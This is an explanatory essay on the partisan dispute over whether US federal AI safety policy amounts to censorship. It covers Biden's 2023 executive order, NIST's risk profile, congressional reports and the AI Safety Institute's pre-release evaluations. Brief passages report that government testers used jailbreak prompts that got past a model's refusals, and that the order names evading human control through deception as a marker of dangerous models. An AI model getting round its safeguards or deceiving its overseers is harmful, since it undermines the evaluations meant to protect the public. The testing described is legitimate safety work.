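# The Framing of AI Safety as Progressive Censorship and the Partisan Split over Federal AI Safety Policy in the United States

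## AI safety, content moderation and how federal policy is made

Federal AI safety policy in the United States consists of executive orders, agency guidelines and bills, mostly since 2023, meant to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Many Republicans describe it as a continuation of an earlier effort by officials and academics to suppress conservative speech on social media. The Republican Party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Democrats have mostly defended AI safety policy as protection against dangers ranging from biological weapons to biased software.

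The charge of censorship predates federal AI safety policy and grew out of disputes over social media posts about the 2020 election and COVID-19. Critics could extend it to AI because officials in Washington had come to use "AI safety" to refer to misinformation and bias as well as threats to millions of lives.

### Two meanings of AI safety

In its narrow sense, AI safety refers to preventing catastrophic risk, meaning mass harm from AI through weapons, cyberattacks or the loss of human control over a system. Researchers still use the phrase this way. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study that sorts research papers by subject, defines safety as the work of aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against such dangers. It puts discrimination, privacy loss and unaccountable decisions under a separate heading, AI ethics, along with most work on social bias in language models, the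 systems behind chatbots. The study calls these definitions its main design decision, so the boundary is a convention, though a common one.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a much broader definition, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI. This includes work on bias, misinformation and invasions of privacy as well as on terrorism and autonomous systems that act against human interests. They think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, yet treat work on bias or misinformation as marginal in practice. Their case is partly political, because the boundaries of a field affect who counts as an expert, and they want people who study social harms to take part when politicians discuss AI safety.

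The two kinds of work also share techniques. A safety evaluation, in Harding and Kirk-Giannini's example, might test whether a model will produce hate speech or instructions for making dangerous chemicals. Developers can use similar means to filter hateful text and hazardous technical information out of training data, and can train a model on human judgements to refuse requests for either. A legislator who wants the government to support one kind of work and keep out of the other therefore has to distinguish them by subject rather than by method.

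Vice President Kamala Harris presented the broad sense of AI safety as the government's own in a London speech on November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed his order and the day before she appeared at a British summit on AI safety. *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) begins with the catastrophic risks of AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-formulated bioweapons. Harris then described a pensioner who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, and a public that cannot tell fact from fiction amid "AI-enabled mis- and disinformation". She concluded that governments had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk" to define AI safety.

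Harris's staff meant her broader definition of AI safety as an argument about which harms to tackle. A White House background note, passed on to other journalists by Bilbassy-Charters (2023) in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*, has a section headed "Defining AI Safety". In it, officials acknowledged that many people in the debate wanted an overriding focus on catastrophic threats, and wrote that Harris would make the case for tackling both kinds of harm. Their summary of her vision included the words "we restrict the spread of mis and disinformation".

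In the same speech, Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), which would write standards for testing AI models. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. The speech imposed no duties, and its definition of AI safety is weak evidence of what the institute's staff later did. But the institute's name included "AI safety", a term Harris had just broadened to cover misinformation, and Republicans in Congress were already investigating the government's earlier work on misinformation.

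### Content moderation and jawboning

Content moderation is how a platform such as Facebook or YouTube limits what its users post. *Supreme Court Decides Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), by the law firm Faegre Drinker, lists the usual measures: warning labels, deletion, "demotion" (making a post less visible) and the suspension or banning of users. The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, restrains the government rather than private companies, so a user whose post Facebook deletes ordinarily has no First Amendment claim against Facebook. Mayer Brown (2024) explained that this is why the plaintiffs in the leading case on the subject sued federal officials rather than the companies.

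Jawboning may let officials get around that restraint. In *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation*, the legal journalist Howe uses the word for informal efforts by officials to persuade outsiders to act. In the disputes described here, it means informal government pressure on companies to suppress speech. Officials may criticise a platform or tell it that a post is false, but they may not threaten to punish it for leaving lawful speech online. The hard cases are those in which an official makes a polite request to a company that knows the government can regulate or sue it.

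### Elections, science grants and COVID-19

Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in 2018, without a dissenting vote, to protect federal networks and critical infrastructure from attack. During the 2020 election, state and local election officials also sent CISA posts that seemed false, and its staff forwarded them to the platforms, a practice they called "switchboarding". In one case, a Maryland official emailed several tweets about postal ballots to Brian Scully, who led the work. Scully sent them to Twitter, which replied that it had acted on them under its own policies.

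The fullest Republican account is the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Mechanics of Government Censorship*, published in 2025 under its chairman, Ted Cruz. It describes the forwarding as censorship by an agency that had no authority for it, and its investigators say that no one at CISA or its parent department could name a statute that allowed the work. They rely on Scully's testimony, which supports both sides. He said that the platforms made their own decisions under their own rules, but accepted that they would not have acted on the posts if nobody had flagged them. CISA stopped forwarding posts in 2022, which Scully attributed to the burden on its staff. Jen Easterly, the agency's director under Biden, maintained that it "does not and has never censored speech", as ABC News reported in *The Supreme Court rules for Biden administration in a social media dispute*.

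A second dispute concerns the Election Integrity Partnership, a research group that the Stanford Internet Observatory organised with three other institutions in the summer of 2020. CISA interns who were also Stanford students had suggested the idea. The Senate Commerce Committee saw the partnership as an instrument of the state that sent platforms more than 600 reports in the two months before the election and graded their speech rules until several companies tightened them. Alex Stamos, the observatory's director, gave a different account in the House Judiciary Committee's *Interview of Alexander Stamos* (2023). He said the partnership could not remove or label anything, but referred posts that clearly broke a platform's rules, including false statements that favoured candidates of each party. He also said it had invited the Republican National Committee to send in reports but got no answer.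 Critics had said that the group put misinformation labels on 22 million tweets. According to Stamos, that figure was an estimate, made after the project ended, of how many tweets had mentioned the rumours under study.

Both accounts come from interested parties, but they disagree less about the facts than about what to call them. Both date the partnership's public funding to after the 2020 election, and the committee cites a $3 million grant in the summer of 2021 from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much university research. The dates undercut part of the Republican case, which blames the Biden administration in its subtitle, because the 2020 forwarding and the founding of the partnership took place during Donald Trump's first term. The Republican case is stronger on what came next. In January 2021 CISA, which had a mandate against foreign hackers, replaced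 a task force on foreign influence with a team that dealt with false information from any source. By then researchers agreed that most election rumours were American in origin, so the agency's work now extended to what citizens told one another about an election.

Democrats saw a different danger in the same posts. *Exhausting and Dangerous* (2022), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Reform, argued that lies about how elections worked had fed attempts to overturn legitimate results and increased threats against the people who run them. Democrats also cited foreign interference, which did not always favour one side. Stamos described Chinese and Iranian networks of fake accounts in 2022 that mostly promoted progressive ideas and attacked Republican candidates.

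AI entered the argument through science grants. The National Science Foundation had opened a programme on trust in communication systems, arguing that misinformation endangered ordinary activities such as finding work and assessing security threats. In February 2024 Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee and its subcommittee on the "weaponization" of government published a report on these awards. According to The Washington Times (2024), the report put their total at nearly $40 million, including $750,000 for WiseDex, a University of Michigan tool meant to help platforms enforce their rules. The investigators called such projects "AI-powered censorship and propaganda tools", and Representative Harriet Hageman of Wyoming, a member of the panel, repeated the phrase in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI* (2026). A further report, in December 2024, extended the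 complaint from the use of AI in content moderation to the regulation of AI models themselves.

Three Democrats on the House Science Committee responded to the first report the next day in a statement from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee* (2024). They called the inquiry intimidation of scientists, some of whom had received death threats, and said it helped China, Russia, Iran and North Korea spread disinformation among Americans. The Republican view prevailed after Trump returned to office. In 2025 the NSF ended its misinformation grants because they were no longer among its priorities, according to Eos, a science magazine. The cancellations reached well beyond content moderation. Myers (2025), in *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation*, found that they included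 research on evading censors in China and a tool for detecting AI-fabricated videos.

The most direct evidence of government pressure on platforms comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2021 White House officials urged platforms to act against false claims about vaccines, and Biden said publicly that misinformation there was "killing people". Missouri, Louisiana and five individuals sued. A federal judge in Louisiana found that officials had coerced the companies or significantly encouraged them, and an appeals court largely agreed. In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Murthy v. Missouri*, by six votes to three, because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case. According to Howe, Justice Amy Coney Barrett could find no firm link between particular officials and particular removals, because the platforms had moderated similar posts long before the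 officials spoke to them. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in dissent that officials had "continuously harried and implicitly threatened Facebook" and that the company had repeatedly yielded.

The majority never decided whether the officials had broken the law, so the parties continued to disagree on that question. Fortune (2024) quoted Biden's press secretary, who spoke of "unfounded Republican attacks" on public servants, and Louisiana's attorney general, who said the court had given the government "a free pass".

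Two months later Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company Meta, wrote to Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee. He said senior officials had "repeatedly pressured our teams for months" over COVID-19 posts, including jokes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Zuckerberg Says White House ‘Pressured’ Meta to Pull Covid Posts* (2024). He called the pressure wrong and regretted giving way, but accepted that the decision to remove posts had been Meta's. Republicans took the letter as proof. Tom Emmer, the House majority whip, posted that it "leaves no room for doubt", as quoted in The Hill's *House Republicans take victory lap over Mark Zuckerberg letter* (2024). The White House replied in a statement to Fox News, quoted in apdillon's *Zuckerberg's letter to Jordan*, that it had "encouraged responsible actions" in a deadly pandemic. The letter is good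 evidence that the pressure was real and sustained, since it comes from the company that was pressured. The Supreme Court had left open whether such pressure amounted to coercion.

No court has settled the question since. In March 2026 the Trump administration and the plaintiffs agreed to a consent decree, a settlement that a judge can enforce. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* (2026), it bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and CISA from threatening to punish the major platforms over protected speech, but still lets them share information and say that a post is wrong. Particle News reported that the decree covers only the plaintiffs' own accounts and contains no admission of wrongdoing. Because the government's lawyers worked for a president who already agreed with the plaintiffs, the settlement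 adds little evidence about what happened in 2021. CISA's election work had largely ended by then, according to testimony from the Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute critical of the cuts.

### How federal rules and bills are made

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. A president can issue one without a vote in Congress, so a later president can revoke it the same way. An order can tell agencies how to buy and use AI or what standards to write. It can bind private companies only where the Constitution or an existing law gives the president that power. When a president revokes an order, regulations that an agency formally adopted under it usually stay in force until the agency repeals them, which generally requires giving public notice and inviting comments.

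Much federal work on AI is voluntary guidance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, publishes methods for testing AI systems and managing their risks, but companies are not fined for ignoring them. Guidance can still matter, because agencies may write it into contracts and companies may not want to displease a government that could regulate them. As with jawboning, people can therefore disagree about how voluntary compliance is.

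Lasting obligations require a statute. Harris acknowledged this in London when she called the AI companies' voluntary commitments "an initial step" and asked for legislation. A bill goes first to a committee, whose chair comes from the majority party and largely controls which bills advance. At a markup, committee members debate the text, vote on amendments and decide whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Most bills never get that far, and any that has not become law when a two-year Congress ends must start again in the next one.

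In the Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, even though a simple majority is enough for final passage. Republicans began 2025 with 53 seats, so a bill that all of them supported still needed seven other senators. Sponsors commonly get around this difficulty by using reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions without a real budgetary purpose. Another common way is to attach their text to a bill that Congress feels bound to pass, such as the annual defence bill. Once both chambers approve the same text, the president can sign or veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

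Federal law can also displace state law, which is called preemption. Congress may set a minimum and let states demand more, or it may bar states from regulating a subject at all, even if it sets no detailed federal rule of its own. A president cannot ordinarily cancel a state's AI law by executive order alone. Those who want one national standard therefore need Congress, and in the Senate they usually need votes from both parties.

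## What the 2023 executive order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on October 30, 2023. It fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, most of them devoted to tasks for federal agencies, usually with deadlines. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, therefore classes the order as applying mainly to the government. Until Trump revoked it in January 2025, the order legally required companies that trained the largest models to send reports to the government. Its guidance for the rest of the private sector was voluntary.

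Biden's order covered both senses of AI safety. Its statement of purpose lists "fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation" among the harms of irresponsible AI, along with risks to national security. But the legal duties it placed on companies concerned weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, while it addressed bias and synthetic media almost entirely through guidance and instructions to agencies.

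### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 contains the binding duties. In it, Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown an intent to develop one. The legal authority was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The term "dual-use foundation model" covers general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that perform well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples of such tasks are helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition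 even if its developer had added safeguards.

Such a company had to report its training plans and its protections against intruders. It also had to report who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), how it guarded them, the results of its red-team tests, and any steps it took to meet safety objectives. Owners of very large computing clusters had to disclose the clusters' locations and computing power.

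A developer cannot know before training how dangerous a model will be, so the order relied on the amount of training computation until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. The order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

Engineers commonly estimate training computation as 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter when the model processes a token and four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it. For a model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens:

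6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26

This model just crosses the threshold. Training the same model on 16 trillion tokens would take 0.96 × 10^26 operations, which falls short, although users might hardly notice the difference. A biological model with 10 billion parameters, trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, would cross its own threshold by the same proportion.

The threshold for clusters was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre with fast internal connections. At that speed, a cluster would take a million seconds, or 11 to 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations. In real training, clusters run well below their theoretical maximum speed, so a few weeks is more realistic.

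Computation is a crude measure of danger, since a smaller model with better data or training methods can outperform a larger one. Biden told the department to update the conditions regularly for both models and clusters.

Section 4.2 also required the department to propose rules for cloud computing companies under a separate law on national emergencies. American providers would have to report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks, and make sure their foreign resellers checked customers' identities. Companies would have to comply only once the department had issued final rules.

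If a developer's tests showed that its model could help someone build a biological weapon, the section required the developer to report the result and describe any countermeasures, but the order did not bar it from releasing the model. The section did not require companies to get permission to train or release a model, or to change any of its answers.

### Objections to the legal basis

Some objections to the reporting duty concerned its legal basis, the Defense Production Act, rather than speech. Congress passed the act at the start of the Korean War, largely so that the president could put military orders ahead of civilian ones. Opponents argued that there was no shortage of AI to relieve, and that Biden was using a wartime supply law to supervise a new technology in peacetime. The order's drafters tried to answer this by saying the reports were meant to ensure "the continuous availability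 of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence.

The act's information-gathering provisions gave the government a better argument. They let officials question companies about industries that matter to defence, and the Commerce Department had used them for industrial surveys for years. That precedent supports a one-off questionnaire about computing clusters fairly well, but is weaker support for a standing duty to hand over safety test results for every large model, which looks more like the beginning of regulation.

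Opponents also objected that Biden was acting without Congress, which had passed no law on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. By 2023 the Supreme Court had become sceptical of agencies that claimed large new powers under old statutes, and the next president could revoke the order. But most of the order directed federal agencies, which presidents routinely do. Trump had done so in December 2020 with Order 13960, on trustworthy AI in government, and Biden assigned the responsibilities under that order to new chief AI officers in each agency. So the objection applies mainly to the reporting duty in section 4.2. Someone could object to Biden imposing that duty by order and still want Congress to enact it.

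### The definition of red-teaming

Section 3(d) defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...". Its examples of flaws begin with "harmful or discriminatory outputs", followed by unforeseen behaviour and the risks of misuse. Many developers already tested for all of these. The definition mattered politically because it was connected to the reporting duty.

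Companies had to report the results of red-team tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). If NIST's guidance had followed the order's whole definition of red-teaming, a company might have had to tell the government how its model answered questions about race or sex. Critics who regarded AI safety as censorship could point to this possibility.

The rest of section 4.2 makes this possibility seem less likely. It calls for "relevant" tests of models that the order defines by their danger to security. Before NIST's guidance was ready, companies had to report on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and "the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events", but not on discrimination or misinformation. The phrase about influencing events more likely means a model that acts through other programs, since it refers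 to software and tools and appears alongside hazardous abilities such as self-replication, though it is vague enough that a suspicious reader could take it to include propaganda. The definition left room for later guidance on discriminatory outputs, but companies did not have to report on them at first.

### Labels for synthetic content

Section 4.5 deals with synthetic content, meaning images, video, audio or text that an algorithm has generated or significantly altered. The Commerce Department had 240 days to report on ways to label such content, detect it and trace its origin. The report also had to cover ways to stop AI systems from producing child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images of real people. The department then had another 180 days to issue guidance. After that, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies for the president, would tell agencies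 how to label and authenticate their own publications so that the public could trust official material.

One of the methods was watermarking, which the order defines as embedding hard-to-remove information in AI output. A watermark can show that a picture came from an AI system, but not whether the picture is misleading, so a faked speech and a harmless cartoon could carry the same mark. Watermarks differ in this respect from the warnings that platforms had attached to disputed posts about COVID-19.

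Section 4.5 did not require private companies or individuals to label anything. But it told the officials in charge of federal purchasing rules to consider amending them in light of the guidance, so companies that sold to the government might eventually have faced labelling conditions in their contracts.

### Civil rights and the government's own AI

Section 7 is about discrimination and mostly concerns enforcing existing laws. Biden told the Attorney General to coordinate federal civil rights offices' work on algorithmic discrimination, in which an automated system treats or affects a legally protected group differently without justification. The Attorney General also had to report within a year on AI in criminal justice, including sentencing, bail and predictive policing.

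The order also required the Department of Labor to advise federal contractors on automated hiring, and the housing department to explain how fair housing law applied to tenant-screening software. The health department had to plan for the use of algorithms in public benefits, including ways for people to appeal to a human reviewer. Biden could only encourage independent regulators, so he asked two of them to consider requiring mortgage and credit companies to check their lending models for bias. These provisions concerned decisions about jobs, homes and benefits rather than what a chatbot tells its users.

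The language of these provisions was nonetheless partisan in places. Biden wrote that AI policy had to be consistent with "my Administration's dedication to advancing equity and civil rights" and cited his earlier order on racial equity. The plan for public benefits had to cover whether algorithms "achieve equitable and just outcomes". Many Republicans object to "equity" because they take it to mean equal results for groups rather than equal treatment of individuals. They could fairly read this part of the order as a political programme, even though its legal basis was mostly old civil rights law.

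The provision closest to regulating speech is in section 10, which covers the government's own use of AI. It required the Office of Management and Budget to give agencies recommendations on testing generative AI and on safeguards against "discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe, or deceptive outputs". An agency can reasonably want a chatbot that does not mislead the public about its services, but people with different politics will disagree about what counts as "misleading" or "inflammatory".

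The same section required the office to find a way to align agencies' AI contracts with its guidance. A developer that sold one model to both the government and the public might have preferred to meet the government's terms everywhere rather than maintain two versions. The requirement could then have indirectly influenced what private users could read, depending on how the office wrote its guidance and how much the developer wanted the contract. The provision still gives critics a firmer textual basis than the definition of red-teaming, because it names kinds of expression and connects them to federal money.

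### NIST's list of risks

In July 2024 NIST published *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1), a guide that Biden had requested in section 4.1 of the executive order. It supplements a general framework from January 2023, and both are voluntary. The profile defines twelve risks and suggests actions that organisations can take to manage them. The last column of this table sorts the risks by whether they concern speech, based on NIST's definitions; NIST did not sort them this way.

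| Risk | What it covers | Does it concern speech? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Only as hazardous technical information |
| 2. Confabulation | False content that a model presents with confidence | Partly, as a matter of accuracy |
| 3. Dangerous, violent, or hateful content | Incitement, threats, advice on self-harm or crime, and hateful or stereotyping material | Yes |
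| 4. Data privacy | Leaks and misuse of personal information | No |
| 5. Environmental impacts | Harm from the resources that models consume | No |
| 6. Harmful bias or homogenization | Biased or overly uniform output, and worse performance for some groups or languages | Yes, in part |
| 7. Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on AI systems, aversion to them or emotional entanglement | No |
| 8. Information integrity | Content that blurs fact and opinion, and large misinformation or disinformation campaigns | Yes |
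| 9. Information security | Easier hacking, and attacks on AI systems themselves | No |
| 10. Intellectual property | Unauthorised copying and exposure of trade secrets | Only as copying |
| 11. Obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content | Abusive imagery, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images without consent | Yes, though much of it is illegal |
| 12. Value chain and component integration | Poorly vetted data, software or models from other suppliers | No |

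Four of the twelve risks NIST listed bear directly on speech, and three of those resemble the earlier disputes over social media. The closest is information integrity. NIST's definition, taken from a 2022 White House research plan, describes trustworthy information as accurate, verifiable and open about uncertainty. NIST was concerned with honest mistakes as well as deliberate deception, and cited a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market. Few people would defend that image, but a company that applied the same standard to answers about vaccines or elections would have to decide which claims were established, which the parties had been fighting over since 2020.

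In its entry on bias, NIST observed that image generators asked for pictures of chief executives, doctors, lawyers and judges showed too few women, people with disabilities and members of racial minorities. A developer who wants to correct this has to choose a target, such as the actual make-up of the profession or a more balanced mix. NIST conceded in a footnote that it can be hard to choose a baseline for measuring harm from differences between groups.

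Catastrophic risks make up a smaller share of the list than of the order's binding provisions. NIST limited the profile to risks for which there was already empirical evidence, and set aside "speculative risks" from more advanced systems. The profile therefore has no separate entry for evasion of human control, one of the dangers that defined a dual-use model in the order. On biological weapons, NIST reported that recent studies had found chatbots of the time little more helpful than a search engine. Its caution about evidence was defensible in 2024, but it meant that someone who knew federal AI safety policy only from this document could reasonably have thought the policy was mostly about social harms.

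### What the AI Safety Institute tested

The government's access to models before release depended on voluntary commitments by the companies. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had promised the White House that they would test models before release, partly with outside experts, share information about risks and protect unreleased weights. They also promised to develop watermarks and to prioritise research on bias, discrimination and privacy. The commitments covered both senses of AI safety, as the order did three months later.

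The founding plan for AISI was equally broad. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a law firm's summary of the announcement, lists standards for safety testing along with authenticating AI-generated content and mitigating algorithmic discrimination. Within a year the U.S. Department of Commerce had staffed the institute and created a consortium of about 280 members to support its work.

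On August 29, 2024, the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each agreement set up a framework for giving the institute access to the company's major new models. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding and covered access before and after release.

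AISI published two evaluations under these agreements before Biden left office, both with its British counterpart. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, from November 2024, covers biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, from December 2024, covers the same subjects except safeguards. Newer models have since overtaken both systems, so the choice of subjects matters more here than the scores.

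In biology, the American testers used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Claude did much worse than human experts on most of them, but beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it could use specialised software. The o1 model did about as well as the best comparison models. In the cyber tests, the models attempted 40 exercises from public hacking competitions. Claude solved 32.5% and o1 solved 45%, including three cryptography problems that no comparison model had solved. For software and AI development, the testers asked each model to improve other machine-learning systems. On a scale where 100% was the best human improvement, Claude averaged 57% and o1 averaged 48%.

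Specialists from other agencies helped evaluate o1, including staff from CISA, the agency that Republicans had accused of censoring election posts. CISA's experts reviewed records of the hacking exercises and gave opinions on how difficult and realistic the tasks were.

The safeguards test of Claude came closest to content moderation, because it measured whether the model would refuse certain requests. According to the technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), the American team took its requests from three categories of HarmBench, a public collection of harmful prompts: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, and illegal activities. It left out HarmBench's misinformation and harassment categories. The British team's requests covered some further topics, such as self-harm and fraud.

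US AISI then tried "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and had another AI system score the answers from 1 (no help) to 5 (expert help). Without a jailbreak, 98% of Claude's answers scored 1. With each of the four jailbreaks, at least half scored 4 or 5. The scoring system's instructions describe its task as serving "purposes of content moderation", which critics could quote. But US AISI and UK AISI also wrote that what counts as a harmful request is often subjective, and that their tests were not meant to determine what models should refuse. They were testing whether a company's own safeguards worked. Both technical reports add that the results do not determine whether a model is fit for release.

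The two published evaluations therefore covered much less than NIST's list. They dealt with weapons and hacking, and overlapped with the list's speech items only where requests concerned crime, violence or self-harm. Neither measured political bias, misinformation or hateful language. Two evaluations are a small sample, and AISI could have taken up discrimination later under its founding tasks. Still, its published record supports the charge of censorship much less than the wording of the order or the NIST profile does.

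The tests kept much the same focus after the institute became CAISI. OpenAI later described its work with CAISI as testing models in cyber, chemical-biological and other areas of national security. Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that CAISI had tested models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before their release, looking for ways around the filters meant to block jailbreaks.

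## The argument that AI safety policy is censorship

AISI's published tests dealt with weapons and hacking, so Republicans who call AI safety policy censorship have mostly relied on other evidence. They make their case most fully in two congressional reports. Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee published *Censorship's Next Frontier* in December 2024. The Senate Commerce Committee's autumn 2025 report on CISA ends with a section on AI.

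Together the two reports argue that officials pressed social media companies to suppress lawful posts, and that the administration then put the same concerns about misinformation and harmful bias into its guidance for AI developers. In this account, developers followed the nominally voluntary guidance because the government could investigate or sue them, and their models began to give distorted answers as a result. Officials meanwhile gained access to models before release, which let them act as gatekeepers for what the public could read. Hageman quotes the House staff writing that AI companies "raced to comply with the government's directives".

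The evidence is good for the pressure on social media companies and much thinner for AI.

### From social media posts to AI guidance

Jordan added Amazon to the list of pressured companies at a February 2024 hearing on AI and censorship. He read from an internal email in which someone at Amazon asked whether the administration wanted the company to remove books or cared more about search results (transcript of the House Judiciary Committee's *Hearing on the Weaponization of the Federal Government*, 2024). Alphabet, Google's parent company, told his committee in September 2025 that Biden officials had repeatedly pressed it over COVID-19 videos on YouTube that broke none of its rules. Alphabet also said it had continued to set its own policies.

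The companies gave a milder account of CISA. In replies appended to the Senate Commerce Committee's report, Meta wrote that "our content moderation decisions are our own", and Google said it reviewed flagged posts regardless of who sent them. Reddit and Yahoo said CISA had never contacted them about content on their platforms. These answers are consistent with the testimony that platforms applied their own rules to the posts CISA forwarded, though companies have reasons to deny taking orders.

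The vocabulary did carry over to AI. When the Commerce Department announced NIST's guide to generative AI in July 2024, it listed "mis- and disinformation or hate speech" among the things the guide would help developers reduce. The Senate investigators also correctly pointed out that the order defined red-teaming more broadly than security specialists had, who used the term for simulated attacks on a computer system.

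But "misinformation" refers to different things in the two settings. A platform that acts on a complaint about misinformation removes a person's post, whereas NIST's warnings to developers about false or misleading output concern what their own products tell people. Republicans can fairly answer that this makes the matter more serious, because people who look things up with a chatbot may see one answer instead of a search engine's ten links. That is a reason to care who shapes the answer, but it doesn't establish that the government did.

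The Senate investigators wrote that NIST's guide was "not merely guidance" because NIST also ran a testing programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). They said the programme looked for offensive content and that companies that had signed the White House's voluntary commitments had to take part. Their evidence for this requirement includes AISI's announcement of its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not legally binding. ARIA's pilot was also milder than they described. Developers volunteered chatbots for three tasks, which were discussing television series without spoilers, planning meals and giving travel advice.

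The committee's other AI evidence concerns the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power. In January 2023, a federal task force had recommended that the programme promote diversity and follow Biden's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. The committee read this as a plan to monitor speech. It cited as a suspect award a University of California, Berkeley, project on how well language models can measure income inequality and the representation of race in stories. The project gave nobody power over a chatbot's answers, though one can think it a poor use of public money.

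A heading in the Senate report refers to the Department of Homeland Security's "Plans to Censor AI", but the text below it describes a May 2024 memo that set up a group of lawyers to advise on the department's own use of AI and on threats from the misuse of AI. The investigators object that an earlier memo about the group did not mention the First Amendment. That complaint is fair given the department's history, but the omission does not amount to a plan to censor. The investigators' conclusions are more cautious than the heading. They wrote that it "may have been only a matter of time" before the administration built a censorship regime for AI, and that it was "plausible" that Homeland Security would have monitored the outputs of AI systems. The report's claims about AI are therefore mainly predictions based on what CISA had done.

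### Cruz's letters of 2024

Cruz had made much of this argument a year earlier, in letters that focused on the people behind the policy. In September 2024 he wrote to the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation whose staff had helped the White House draft the order. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, he described the order as a plan to decide "what content Americans can see and share". He noted that the Department of Homeland Security had paid RAND for research on misinformation in 2021 and 2022, and concluded that the people who shaped AI policy had also helped censor social media.

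His best evidence was an April 2024 RAND paper on generative AI and false information. The paper suggested that the government might set requirements for how AI companies moderate content, for example through rules on training data or filters on model outputs. So at least some people close to federal AI policy had considered regulating outputs. But RAND published the paper almost six months after Biden signed the order, which contains no such requirement.

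Elsewhere Cruz overstated his case. He wrote that companies had to report how well their models met "NIST's woke AI 'safety' standards", but the order's reporting requirement at first covered tests for dangers such as biological weapons and software flaws. He also opened with a quotation about a "far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign" as though it described an established fact, when it comes from the dissent in *Murthy v. Missouri*. Cruz credited it to Justice Clarence Thomas, but SCOTUSblog's *Murthy v. Missouri* lists Justice Samuel Alito as the author, joined by Thomas and Justice Neil Gorsuch.

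In November 2024 Cruz wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland to ask about foreign influence by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit that was about to host a conference in San Francisco with the UK AI Safety Institute (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz argued that the Centre had lobbied in Washington without registering under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for foreign interests to disclose it. He cited the Centre's membership of the US AI Safety Institute's consortium and its apparent influence on a NIST draft about the misuse of powerful models. He warned that adopting European AI policies would also bring European censorship to the United States.

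The letter contains little about whether the Centre wanted to control speech, which is a separate question from whether it had to register. Cruz wrote that believers in severe AI risk define safety in terms of disinformation, "bias and underrepresentation" and risks to the environment. His main source was the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), which covers those subjects but also cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The NIST draft dealt largely with the latter three. His argument was stronger on European law. As Cruz points out, the European Union's AI Act counts the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content" among the risks it regulates, and Americans who fear for free speech have reason to oppose copying that wording.

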